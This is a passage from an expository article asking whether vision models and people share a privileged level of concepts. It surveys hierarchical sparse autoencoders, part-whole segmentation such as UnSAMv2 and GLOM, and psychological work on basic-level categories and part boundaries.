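- **Dominance:** when both are active, "bird" should usually be at least as strong.
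- **Refinement:** when "bird" is active, at least one of the latents beneath it usually should be as well.
- **Correlation:** "bird" should get stronger as the strongest latent beneath it does.

They trained each design three times on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4, a model that handles both text and images. Every SAE had about 6,144 latents, and during evaluation they kept the 64 strongest for each activation. H-SAE has its hierarchy built in. For the other designs, they made latent A the parent of latent B if A was active in at least 90% of the cases where B was, giving more weight to cases where B was strong. They then removed very small groups and latents with hundreds of children. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to test them.

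The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over the three training runs.

| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | Number of levels | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Separate groups | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Nested numbers of active latents | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | none | 0 |

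Most of the hierarchies had hardly any latents below the second level. Only the design by Zaigrajew and colleagues, which nests the number of active latents, went much deeper, with about a third of the latents in its hierarchy at the third level or below. Its lead was smaller on DINOv2, where the share was 16%, compared with 12% for the ordinary SAE.

The deeper levels also add less than one would expect from their number. Specificity rose clearly from the first level to the second but barely changed after that. About 1,700 of this design's latents on CLIP overlapped heavily with a sibling, meaning that more than half of the images that activated either one activated both. So some of the depth probably comes from near-duplicates rather than finer categories.

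Many of the groups make sense. One "birds" latent had various kinds of bird beneath it, and "chicken" divided into roosters, hens and eggs. The group also included angels, probably because of their wings and feathers. A latent for "pool" covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. These have little in common visually, but CLIP seems to have grouped them because of the word "pool" in its training text. An accurate hierarchy of CLIP's concepts can therefore reflect coincidences of English wording as well as visual similarity.

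H-SAE met the requirements that its structure enforces, but its abstractness score was close to zero, meaning that parents were nearly always more specific than their children. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while the latents beneath it had no clear connection to either. Grandien and colleagues attribute this mainly to children that don't represent any coherent concept. Muchane and colleagues' examples came from a language model and a much larger set of activations, so both results could be right. Still, imposing two levels on an SAE doesn't ensure that the levels are meaningful.

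The matching-pursuit SAE produced no hierarchy on CLIP, because similar latents were rarely active together. Linking latents by another measure of how similarly they behave produced a hierarchy of about 500 latents, but the more specific concept was below the more general one in only 3% of its pairs.

All the designs also showed what Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, in which the "bird" latent stays active on robins but gets weaker as the "robin" latent gets stronger. The average correlation between parent and child latents was positive for every design, but each design had many groups in which it was negative. Nested training reduced ordinary absorption but did not remove the soft form. Someone who used the strength of "bird" to judge how birdlike a photograph is could therefore underrate the clearest robins.

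The abstractness scores deserve some caution because they depend on how alike a latent's images are. Klotz and colleagues found that the average of this measure hardly differed between trained SAEs, untrained ones and random activity. However, that average wasn't designed to judge a whole SAE. When Grandien and colleagues checked their score against an established hierarchy of image categories, it put 94% of the pairs in the right order. The score therefore works for well-defined categories, but it is less clear how far to trust it for latents that respond to a mixture of things.

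The overall pattern was similar for all three encoders, so Grandien and colleagues attribute the shallow hierarchies more to how the SAEs were trained than to the encoders. They suggest that less sparse SAEs might do better. They also propose fixing the top of the hierarchy in advance and having the SAE learn the rest. *Digging Deeper* (2026) does something similar for image classifiers. The user supplies top-level concepts, such as "apple", and an SAE is used to search for finer ones beneath them, such as "red apple".

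### Who chooses the levels

A critic can object that these methods replace one arbitrary number with several. In Grandien and colleagues' tests, the nested dictionaries had 96, 288, 672, 1,440, 2,976 and 6,144 latents, and H-SAE had 361 parents with 16 children each. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, divide 8,192 latents for CLIP patches into six groups, with about 0.8% in the first and 54% in the last. Neither the images nor the encoder determined any of these numbers. Researchers who keep several levels also still have to choose the total size. In Klotz and colleagues' tests on CLIP, SAEs with nested dictionaries matched the bird labels best at 256 latents but responded best to the removal of objects from scenes at 2,048.

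Bussmann and colleagues reply that the exact number and sizes of the nested dictionaries hardly matter. They compared three, five and ten nested dictionaries for Gemma 2 and concluded that "the exact number of groups is not critical". They also tried drawing new sizes at random throughout training and got similar results, with only slight losses on some measures. Grandien and colleagues' results add some support, because the number of training levels didn't determine the depth of the hierarchy. Six nested dictionary sizes produced hierarchies with mostly two levels. In H-SAE, by contrast, the designers fix the depth.

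The reply is only partly convincing. Compared with three groups, using ten slightly reduced absorption, but the SAE's reconstructions preserved much less of the language model's performance and its latents were harder to interpret. We would expect this if nesting stops "labrador" from absorbing "dog" only when a group boundary falls between them. Random sizes let the boundary fall anywhere, but the analyst still decides how often to draw small and large sizes. These comparisons also measured overall performance, not whether "dog" ended up above "labrador" each time.

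If random sizes do work as well as fixed ones, this supports the claim that the hierarchy is natural but not the claim that its levels are. Training would then order latents from more general to more specific, with no fixed boundaries between groups. "Bird" could reliably come before "robin" without either belonging to a privileged level.

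## Parts and wholes in images

Including both "bird" and "robin" in a dictionary does not determine how much of the picture a concept should cover. That is a question about the part hierarchy, because making "bird" more specific gives kinds of bird, such as "robin", and never parts of a bird, such as "wing".

Kinds and parts also support different inferences. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, point out that what is true of cars in general, such as having wheels, is true of every kind of car but not of every part. Some properties do pass from a whole to its parts. If a car is in Paris, so is its engine.

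An image patch on a wheel's rim belongs to the wheel, a car and a line of traffic, and all three labels are correct. Choosing the right level of description for that patch therefore requires deciding both how large a thing to describe and how specific a name to use.

An SAE latent's name is a poor guide to how much of the image it describes. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) note in *Beyond Semantics* that a latent labelled "dog" may combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to fur. They tested SAEs for CLIP by cropping each image twice, with the second crop shifted by one patch, and measuring how far each latent's activity moved within the area that both crops shared. Latents that depended on local content mostly stayed in place, while latents that drew on the wider image tended to move. The largest group was stable, but there were separate peaks among the unstable latents.

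### One click, several masks

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) produces a small, a medium and a large mask for each click, using three fixed slots in its last stage. Yu and colleagues point out that SAM's training masks cover objects of many sizes but don't record which masks are parts of which. This makes it hard for the model to learn how a part relates to a whole, such as a hub to a wheel. Three slots are also too few when a click falls inside four or five nested things.

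UnSAMv2 has one slot, whose mask depends on its continuous size setting, g. Yu and colleagues generated its training masks from 6,000 images without human labels. One program divides each image into regions. Regions that are large enough, and larger than the regions they substantially overlap, count as whole objects. Another program works inside each object and merges neighbouring patches that have similar activations in a vision encoder. It does this at a series of thresholds, which produces small pieces nested inside larger ones. Each mask then receives the value

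g = 0.9 × (√A − √Amin) / (√Amax − √Amin) + 0.1

where A is its area in pixels, and Amin and Amax are the areas of the smallest and largest masks in the same hierarchy.

Suppose the masks for a car range from a badge of 100 pixels to the whole car at 10,000, and a wheel covers 2,500. The square roots of these areas are 10, 100 and 50, so the wheel has g = 0.9 × 40/90 + 0.1 = 0.50. If the program had also grouped the car with its caravan into a whole of 40,000 pixels, the wheel would have g = 0.9 × 40/190 + 0.1 = 0.29, although the wheel itself is the same. Adding a part of 25 pixels to the original hierarchy would raise the wheel's g slightly, to 0.53.

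Yu and colleagues chose a relative measure because a mask of a given size can be a whole object in one photograph and a small part in another. Moving the camera closer enlarges all the masks together and leaves g unchanged. But because g is relative, a value such as 0.5 doesn't correspond to any particular kind of part. It might select a wheel on one car and a door on another.

The value of g also depends on the choice of scale. Without the square roots, the wheel in the original hierarchy would have a g of 0.32, and with logarithms it would have 0.73. The number of steps between a part and the whole doesn't affect g. A wheel and a window of the same area get the same value, even if the hierarchy places the wheel directly under "car" and the window under "door".

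The control works well in practice. Yu and colleagues trained only the last stage of SAM-2, a later version of SAM, which took four hours on two graphics processors. They report these improvements over the SAM models:

| Measure | SAM models | UnSAMv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the intended mask after one click | 58.0% | 73.1% |
| Clicks needed to reach 90% overlap | 5.69 | 4.75 |
| Average recall when outlining a whole image, with up to 1,000 masks | 49.6% | 68.3% |

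Part of the improvement after one click probably comes from the size setting, which gives the model more information than a click alone. The scores show that a model can learn to outline things at many sizes, but not that any one size is privileged. Most of the training masks had a g below 0.4, as we would expect if each whole has many parts.

Yu and colleagues also had a vision-language model choose g from a written request, so that the user's words determine the level. This raised the overlap after one click to 47.3%, compared with 40.4% for the strongest earlier method. In the basic version, the user sets g directly, but the researchers have already decided how large a region must be to count as a whole and how similar patches must be to merge. These thresholds affect which masks are the smallest and largest in each hierarchy, and therefore what every value of g means.

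### Where one part ends and another begins

The size of a part may be open to choice even if its boundaries are not. Xu and Singh (2002) give the example of the upper half of a chair leg together with a bit of the adjoining seat. This is a connected piece of the chair, but calling it a part seems contrived. In *Parts of recognition*, Hoffman and Richards (1984) proposed a geometric rule that explains why.

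If two solid shapes are pushed together at random, their surfaces almost always meet in a concave crease, one that points into the combined object. A candle in a birthday cake forms such a crease where it enters the icing. Hoffman and Richards propose that the visual system divides objects along these creases. Many objects are smooth, so Hoffman and Richards extend the rule to places where the surface curves inward most sharply, such as where a nose joins the face.

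For a flat outline, the rule depends on the curvature κ, which is positive where the outline bulges outward and negative where it dips inward. A boundary lies wherever κ reaches a local minimum below zero. Take the wavy outline y = cos x, with the object below the line. Its curvature is

κ = cos x / (1 + sin² x)^(3/2)

which is 1 at the top of each hill and −1 at the bottom of each valley. The boundaries are in the valleys, so each hill is a part. If the object is above the line instead, all the signs reverse. The boundaries move to the old hilltops, and the same line divides into different parts.

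People's perception changes in the same way. When a well-known drawing of a staircase appears to flip over, two dots that seemed to lie on one step seem to lie on two adjacent steps. People divide the outline in the face–goblet illusion into a forehead, nose, lips and chin when they see a face, and into a base, stem and bowl when they see a goblet. Hoffman and Richards also showed people a half-moon with a wavy edge and asked which of two others looked more like it. The first had the same wavy edge, but with the object on the other side. The second had a mirror-reversed edge with two of its parts swapped. Nearly everyone chose the second. Singh and Hoffman (2001), in *Part-based representations of visual shape*, list further evidence, including the finding that a shape with a concave corner stands out among shapes with convex corners, but not the reverse.

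The rule is a strong candidate for a natural way to locate part boundaries. It needs no catalogue of part shapes, and the boundaries it finds on a solid object don't move when the viewer does. It also tends to divide objects where they bend, because a crease between two parts remains when one of them moves slightly. This helps in recognising objects such as a hand, whose outline changes completely when it closes into a fist.

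But natural boundaries don't imply a natural level. At one resolution, the rule makes the nose a part of the face, and at a finer one it makes a wart a part of the nose. Hoffman and Richards accept that an object generally has a nested hierarchy of parts, and leave the question of scale open.

Even at a single scale, the rule doesn't always determine the parts. An L-shaped block has only one concave crease, at the inside corner, and a cut from there could plausibly continue in three ways. In *Parsing silhouettes*, Singh, Seyranian and Hoffman point out that on an outline the rule gives only the points where cuts should begin or end. They propose that people prefer the shortest cuts, other things being equal.

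Hoffman and Singh (1997), in *Salience of visual parts*, add that how noticeable a part is depends at least on its size relative to the whole, how far it sticks out and how strong its boundary is. This might explain why a nose seems a more obvious part of a face than a wart. However, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each factor to get a single preferred level of description from them.

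The rule also misses some things that people readily call parts. Tversky and Hemenway mention the screen of a television, which lies inside the outline and doesn't affect its shape. The robin's red breast is similar, since colour marks its edge, which need not have a crease.

### The parts people list

Tversky and Hemenway studied parts using the attributes people list for things. They took the lists that Rosch's students had produced for furniture, tools and other objects, and separated the parts, such as the seat of a chair, from other attributes, such as "comfortable". For plants and animals, they collected new lists for general categories such as "animal" and "bird" and used another team's lists for specific ones such as "robin". Judges then corrected both sets, mainly by adding attributes that were true of a category but missing from its list. The table shows what share of the attributes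 were parts.

| Lists | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, as listed | 38% | 66% | 58% |
| Objects, after correction | 20% | 64% | 60% |
| Plants and animals, as listed | 25% | 70% | 46% |
| Plants and animals, after correction | 40% | 52% | 38% |

The share is highest at the basic level in every row. This is better evidence on the first of the five tests than Rosch's attribute counts, which kept rising below the basic level. In the uncorrected lists, the number of parts also peaks at the basic level.

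This peak in the number of parts partly reflects what people think is worth mentioning. A desk lamp has the same parts as other lamps, but students listed fewer parts for "desk lamp" than for "lamp". Tversky and Hemenway suggest that people mention what distinguishes a thing from others at the same level. A trunk distinguishes a tree from grass but not a pine from an oak. After the judges' corrections, the number of parts for objects no longer dropped from the basic level to the more specific one. Murphy reads the averages from Tversky and Hemenway's graph as about 0.4, 5.8 and 6.0, from the most general level to the most specific.

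Counting parts also clarifies the earlier puzzle about living things, where "sparrow" added little to "bird". Tversky and Hemenway included the more general categories "plant" and "animal" and found that the number of parts rose sharply at "bird", "fish", "tree" and "flower". When they counted all attributes together, the pattern was too weak to identify a basic level.

Two further comparisons help explain the rise. Basic-level categories, such as different kinds of furniture, mostly differ from one another in their parts, while the narrower categories within each one mostly share parts. For example, a typical part was shared by nine of ten kinds of table, but a typical non-part attribute was shared by only two. "Table" is therefore about as general as a category can be while its members still share most of their parts.

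The lists also suggest a preferred level in the part hierarchy. Students listed seats, engines and wheels, but not the parts of those parts. Other students, rating how good each part was, gave high ratings to parts that are both easy to see and important to how the object works, such as the seat of a chair and the keys of a piano. Agreement between raters was modest, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.66 depending on the object. But the experimenters named the whole object each time, and someone asked about an engine might well list pistons and valves. The preferred parts may simply be those one step below whatever the question names, which would make them as relative as the values of g.

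These lists show that parts correlate with the basic level, but not that parts make a level basic. Murphy's coloured paper patterns, which all had the same rectangular outline, test whether they do. Judges found an average of 0.5 parts at the top level, 1.25 in the middle and 1.9 at the bottom, so parts were not concentrated in the middle. Other features were concentrated there, and people still confirmed middle-level names fastest, in 688 milliseconds, compared with 776 for bottom-level names and 779 for top-level names. They also rated two patterns from the same middle-level category as more alike (6.5 out of 9) than two that shared only a top-level category (2.2).

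Tversky and Hemenway (1991), in *Parts and the basic level in natural categories and artificial stimuli*, objected that the patterns resembled postage stamps more than real objects. The patterns had no functions, and function is mainly what unites a category like "furniture". They also shared one overall shape, which is normal for types of chair but not for furniture in general. On this view, even the top level of Murphy's hierarchy was comparable to a subordinate level, so the experiment couldn't reveal anything about the basic level.

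Murphy (1991), in *More on parts in object concepts*, agreed that the patterns were unnatural and that the experiments were worth repeating with more realistic ones, but pointed out that the patterns had produced the usual signs of a basic level on three measures. Murphy also replied that requiring functions and distinctive shapes assumes that these properties matter, when the experiment was meant to find out which properties do.

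Murphy's evidence shows that people can prefer a level without distinctive parts, but not that parts are unimportant for real objects. The parts of ordinary objects usually make a category both more informative and more distinctive, the two qualities Murphy and Brownell use to explain the preferred level. Murphy also suggests that the visual system may pick out parts first, and that people may then learn categories using those parts as features. If so, the two hierarchies are linked, because how people divide an object into parts influences which kinds they find natural.

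### Who fixes the number of levels

Some researchers have tried to make neural networks represent parts and wholes explicitly. Capsule networks, an early attempt, were supposed to identify parts and infer which wholes they belonged to. Levi and van der Wilk (2025), in *SynDaCaTE*, knew of no evidence that these networks learn to do this efficiently. Testing it requires images with known parts, and they considered labelling the parts in ordinary photographs expensive and ambiguous. They therefore generated artificial images in which lines form characters and characters form words.

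A prominent capsule network needed more of these artificial images than an ordinary image network to learn to classify single objects. The two performed about equally well when a third network gave them information about the parts, so the capsule network's main difficulty was finding the parts rather than combining them. The images have an unambiguous hierarchy only because their designers chose what counts as a part.

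In 2021, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed a design called GLOM, in which each location in an image has one vector for every level of the part hierarchy. A patch on the rim of a wheel could have one vector for the wheel, another for the car and a third for the traffic. The network repeatedly adjusts these vectors until they match across locations that belong to the same part or whole. All the patches in the wheel then have the same wheel vector, and all the patches in the car, including those in the wheel, have the same car vector. Each of these "islands" of matching vectors represents a part or a whole.

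The number of islands can vary, so nobody has to specify how many wheels a picture contains. But the designer chooses one number of levels for every image, as in SAEs with a built-in hierarchy of concepts. With 196 patches and five levels, for example, the network would produce 980 vectors for both a photograph of a blank wall and one of a crowded street.

GLOM was proposed without a working implementation, and researchers have found it difficult to build. Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, report that their earlier version failed when it had to represent several levels. Their new version links a part to its whole by the angle between their vectors. The vectors can rotate, but the network should keep the angle between them constant, so that a lip, for instance, stays linked to its face.

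Their main example shows a face divided at five levels, from fine to coarse. They take the number of levels as given and leave quantitative results to a later paper. The example therefore illustrates a possible hierarchy but doesn't show that five levels describe a face better than four or six.

Hoffman and Richards's rule suggests that the number of levels should depend on the object. A smooth egg has no concave regions, so it has no parts under the rule, while a face has parts at several scales. Someone still has to choose which scales to examine, or accept those the photograph allows. In a close-up of a face, the nose and a wart can both be parts, but in a photograph taken from across the street, the wart may be smaller than a pixel.

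## Whether different learners arrive at the same level

In GLOM and several of the hierarchical SAEs, designers fix the number of levels before training. The third of the five tests is whether separate learners settle on the same level without being designed to, which would be better evidence for a privileged level. The strength of that evidence depends on how independent the learners are.

### Repeated training runs

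The easiest comparison is between SAEs that differ only in their initial random numbers. Latent 12 in one dictionary needn't correspond to latent 12 in another, so a program has to match them up before anyone can compare them. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, define the stability of two dictionaries as

stability = highest possible average of cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)

where each direction dᵢ in one dictionary has its own partner d′ᵢ in the other, and the program searches for the pairing with the highest average. Two dictionaries with the same directions in a different order score 1.

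Fel and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,000 latents on DINOv2 activations, four times per design. The design that keeps the k largest weights scored 0.54 for stability between runs, and a standard SAE with a sparsity penalty scored 0.71. As a first approximation, they take a score near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts return in the next run. This doesn't follow from the average alone, which would also be 0.54 if every direction had turned by 57 degrees.

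To fix this, they build each direction as a weighted average of real activations, plus a small correction. They use 32,000 k-means centres instead of the full set of activations to keep this manageable. Stability rose to 0.93, and the SAE still explained 89.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89.5% for the design whose stability was 0.54.

Some of this gain may have causes other than better concepts. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one of the k-means centres, so two runs with the same centres start from the same directions. The directions also spread over far fewer dimensions than before (about 6 instead of 142, by one measure), which makes close matches easier to find. As with clustering, a method can be stable at several levels.

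Stability could single out a level only if it peaked at some dictionary size. *Beyond SAEs* compares three sizes, with three runs for each setting. It also introduces ConSDL, which searches for the best weights for each activation separately, whereas an ordinary SAE computes them in a single step. It then corrects the weights for the shrinkage that the sparsity penalty causes, and it discourages latents that are active together from pointing in nearly the same direction. The table shows stability on CLIP for ConSDL and for the design that keeps the k largest weights. ConSDL's counts of active latents are approximate.

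| Method | Active latents | 3,072 in dictionary | 6,144 | 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k largest weights | 32 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| k largest weights | 64 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| k largest weights | 128 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| ConSDL | 32 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| ConSDL | 64 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| ConSDL | 128 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The results on the second test are poor. In five of the six rows, the smallest dictionary is the most stable, and an even smaller one might be more so. In the sixth, stability peaks slightly at 6,144 latents, but the peak disappears when fewer latents are active or the method changes.

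Larger dictionaries are less reproducible on average, but they contain more reproducible concepts. With 12,288 latents and about 128 active, ConSDL learned roughly 9,000 latents that closely matched latents in the other runs, almost three times as many as the smallest dictionary has in total.

These concepts can also be at a different level from those an ordinary SAE finds in the same encoder. A small ConSDL dictionary had one latent for golden retrievers, while the large one had six similar latents, which responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Two ordinary designs kept a nearly identical general retriever latent at both sizes. Most of ConSDL's new latents describe parts or attributes of a retriever, so this split doesn't follow the hierarchy of kinds.

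*Beyond SAEs* also tests whether different runs produce similar groups of latents. It compares the centres of the groups from each run, and a score of 1 means that the centres match as well as they do when k-means is rerun on a single dictionary. ConSDL scored 1 with about 192 latents per group, 0.96 with 48, 0.94 with 12 and 0.88 with 3. Agreement was highest for the coarsest groups, as expected if averaging over many latents hides small differences between runs.

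Agreement between runs is some evidence that a dictionary is correct. On artificial data with known directions, the correlation between this agreement and recovery of those directions was 0.90. But runs can also produce similar dictionaries that are wrong. In one setting where some directions occurred much more often than others, the matching-pursuit SAE scored 0.60 for agreement between runs and only 0.25 for agreement with the true directions.

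### Different vision models

Agreement between separately trained encoders is harder to dismiss, because they can differ in design and training data. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for concepts shared by three encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP (trained on images paired with text), and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on category labels. The three models share one set of 6,144 latents, but each has its own rule for computing the latents' values and its own directions for rebuilding activations. Each training step converts one randomly chosen model's activations into latent values, then uses those values to rebuild the activations of all three.

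The shared concepts vary widely in level. They include the colours yellow and blue, thin wiry objects, bolts, dogs' faces without the eyes, and animals with open mouths. The researchers picked their eight main examples from the 100 most important latents, so the examples can't show which levels are most common.

How much the models share depends on the measure. More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three models, but often on different patches. When a latent was active on a patch for DINOv2, it was active on that patch for all three models only 27% of the time, averaged over latents. The figure was 34% for SigLIP and 33% for the ViT. For roughly the 100 most important latents, it was between 50% and 80%.

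The training also favors latents that the models share, because a latent that helps reconstruct all three models' activations lowers the loss more than a latent that helps with only one model's. The researchers therefore checked the result against SAEs trained on each model alone. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, and found matches for 38% of the shared latents in the ViT's SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Random directions produced no matches. These percentages may understate what the models have in common, since even two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different latents.

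A few concepts were specific to one model. Some latents were active only for DINOv2 and responded to lines converging in the distance or to tilted scenes. When the researchers generated images to activate a shared latent as strongly as possible, simple patterns such as curves came out larger for DINOv2 than for the other two models. Models can therefore share a concept but respond most strongly to it at different sizes.

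Other researchers compare encoders without extracting concepts. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that the usual measures exaggerate this trend. Some similarity scores rise when activations have more dimensions, even if the networks are unrelated. Networks with more layers also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the most similar pair.

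To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle one network's activations so that they no longer belong to the same inputs as the other's, and count only similarity above what shuffling produces. After this correction, the growing similarity in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items were near neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. To measure agreement about neighbours, the researchers list the k items most similar to each item in each network and calculate the share that appears on both lists. For unrelated networks, the expected share is k/(n − 1) with n items, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 images.

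This suggests that models agree more about fine groupings than about broad ones. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that reading because the comparison changed both the scale and the type of measure. The local measure tested which items are related, while the overall measures depended on distances or other quantities. With matched measures at both scales, the paper finds that vision and language models increasingly agree on which items are related, both among neighbours and in the links that span the whole collection. They agree much less on distances at either scale.

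Even the more optimistic result doesn't show that the models share a common level. In the earlier example of eight photographs, moving the dogs closer to the birds changed the best number of groups from two to four. Every photograph kept the same nearest neighbour, and the shortest set of links connecting all eight stayed the same. Two encoders could therefore match on all these relations and still have different best levels, because the silhouette score depends on distances.

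### Names that models choose

People usually name things at the basic level. In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested whether two models that take images and produce text do the same. They used 50 photographs from each of 565 categories in Ecoset, a collection organised around basic-level names. They asked each model to describe the main subject "in minimal words" and checked whether the reply contained the category's name.

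Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic name for 60.2% of the 28,250 photographs, and Molmo did so for 52.3%. When the prompt asked them to answer as experts, the figures fell to 54.4% and 49.2%. Sawyer and colleagues compare this drop with human experts' shift towards more specific names. Both models also used basic names slightly more often for living things than for other objects.

The preference is much weaker than the one Rosch and colleagues found, where students used basic names about 98% of the time. But the comparison is rough because the replies were scored by a word search. The search finds "car" in "sports car", which names a subordinate category, while a correct synonym may not count. The researchers describe the other replies as superordinate or subordinate, but the word search alone can't distinguish these from mistakes. The expert prompt also made the models name a profession first,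 which used up some of their 30-token limit (a token is a word or piece of a word) and may account for part of the drop.

Sawyer and colleagues think the models acquired the preference from human data. If so, the agreement is weak evidence for a privileged level, because a model trained on captions that people wrote would tend to write "dog" even if that level had no other advantage.

A basic-level vocabulary might still help a learner that didn't invent it. Wang and Cottrell (2015), in *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*, trained a network on 308 basic categories before training it on 1,000 narrower ones. The correct category was among its top five guesses 82.1% of the time, compared with 81.2% both for a network that spent equally long on the narrower categories alone and for one that started with 305 randomly chosen categories. This is a small advantage for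 the basic level, though the random control doesn't show how a carefully chosen set of broader categories would have done.

Online workers chose the 308 basic-level categories, and the researchers settled some disagreements by hand. These categories are at different heights in the dataset's own hierarchy ("wolf" is at 2, "dog" at 5 and "fish" at 9), so the researchers couldn't take them all from a single level.

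### Judging similarity without names

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues compare people and models without asking either to name what an image shows. They showed 473 people sets of three images and asked which was the odd one out. A model's answer is the image left after pairing the two with the most similar activations. Some sets contained broadly different things, some required fine distinctions within a category, and others tested the boundary between categories.

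The table shows how often each model chose the same image as most people did. The figures for people show how often one participant agreed with the majority of the others. Guessing would give 33%.

| Sets of images | People | ViT-B, trained on category labels | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 61.9% | 36.1% | 57.4% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 65.9% | 46.0% | 57.7% |

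The label-trained model differed most from people on the broadest comparisons, where it did little better than guessing. Muttenthaler and colleagues see this as the main weakness of current vision models. For example, a label-trained model placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. DINOv2's shortfall, however, was larger on fine distinctions (8 percentage points) than on broad ones (5 points). So the level at which models and people differ most depends on the model.

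On questions about category boundaries, people agreed with one another 89% of the time. Models trained on labels or on images paired with text scored between 82% and 94%, and the other models scored lower. These questions probably have clearer answers than others, which could explain the results without a peak at a middle level. By contrast, people can sensibly disagree about which of a dog, a fish and a chair is the odd one out.

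The researchers then trained models to imitate human judgements. They adjusted one model, the teacher, to predict people's choices and used it to label many new sets of three images. To build these sets, they divided the images into broad clusters, choosing the number of clusters with the elbow method. They trained other models on the teacher's labels. Agreement with people improved most on sets of broadly different things, where every model reached 66% to 69%. The models' representations also became more like one another, which shows how much a shared teacher can contribute to convergence.

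DINOv2 and its predecessor DINOv1 learned from images alone. Before the extra training, DINOv2 came closest to people's judgements on the broad sets. DINOv1 did best on the fine sets, scoring 62.9%, 3 points below the human figure. Models trained on Ecoset's basic-level labels matched human judgements very poorly. Training on human labels is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to judge similarity roughly as people do.

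Image-only models can share some human judgements at each level, which weakens the objection that models resemble people only because they learned from human words. But people still influence what these models learn. People choose what to photograph and tend to put it in the middle of the frame. DINOv1 never saw category names, but it was trained on ImageNet, whose makers collected photographs category by category. The experimenters also chose how broad each comparison was, so the results don't show that these models have a preferred level, let alone that it is "dog" rather than "animal".

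### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed a theory of when different learners should end up with the same concepts. It concerns summaries of data, which they call latents (in a broader sense than the units of an SAE). Let X₁ to Xₙ be parts of the data, such as patches of a photograph, and let Λ be a summary of them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Independence:** once Λ is known, the parts give no further information about one another. In symbols, P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
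- **Redundancy:** Λ can be recovered from the data after leaving out any one part.

Suppose a photograph shows a lawn in either warm or cool light, and the tint of each of 101 widely spaced patches indicates which with 80% reliability. If the errors are independent and the patches have nothing else in common, the light meets the first condition, because someone who knows it learns nothing about one patch from another. It very nearly meets the second as well, because if one patch is covered, a majority of the other 100 would indicate the wrong light in fewer than one in a million photographs. With only three patches, covering one would leave two, which would disagree 32% of the time.

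The conditions rule out summaries that include too little or too much. If the grass is short throughout some photographs and long throughout others, a summary that gives only the light fails the first condition, because seeing long grass in one patch still makes long grass more likely in the next. A summary that also records a daisy in one patch fails the second, because nobody could infer the daisy from the other patches. For a given set of parts, the theory therefore determines a level of detail without needing a setting like dictionary size, though real data require some tolerance for small errors.

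Wentworth and Lorell also prove that learners who make the same predictions about the data can translate natural latents into one another. In the simplest case, the data has two parts. Suppose that, given Ann's summary, the two parts are independent, and that Bob's summary can be recovered from either part alone. If Ann's summary left any doubt about Bob's, she could settle it by looking at the first part, and would then learn something new about the second. Independence rules this out, so her summary must determine Bob's. If both summaries meet both conditions, each determines the other, and they differ only in how they are expressed.

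This is the strongest theoretical reason in the debate to expect independent learners to agree. But the result applies only once the parts are fixed, and the world can be divided into parts in many ways. If the parts are patches of one lawn, the natural latent might describe the light and the grass. If they are individual robins, it would describe what robins are generally like, such as their usual colouring and song. Leaving out one robin would hardly change that description, and someone who knew it would learn little more about one robin by studying another. If the parts are whole species of birds, the latent would describe birds in general. Each summary can be natural for its own set of parts, so "robin" and "bird" can both qualify.

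The theory doesn't guarantee that every set of parts has a natural latent. Neighbouring patches often share an edge or a local texture that appears nowhere else in the image. A summary fails the first condition if it leaves out this detail, but may fail the second if it includes it. Mencattini and colleagues found that a DINOv2 patch is easier to predict from its neighbours than from distant patches, which suggests this problem is common. Widely spaced patches avoid much of it, but the right spacing depends on the size of the thing in the picture. For example, if patches are so far apart that they share only the lawn, most of them will miss a robin standing on it.

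## Which level a network computes with

The fourth of the five tests is whether a network computes with units at a particular level, which could be true even if no other network shared that level. Finding units that people can interpret isn't enough to show this. A language model with random weights has learned nothing, yet SAEs trained on one can score about as well on common measures of interpretability as SAEs trained on a trained model. One possible reason is that the text already has the structure the SAE finds, and random layers largely preserve it. Some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but average scores often can't show whether a given SAE has found them. Klotz and colleagues' results for images are a related warning, although they varied the SAE and not the encoder.

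### Comparing levels by intervening

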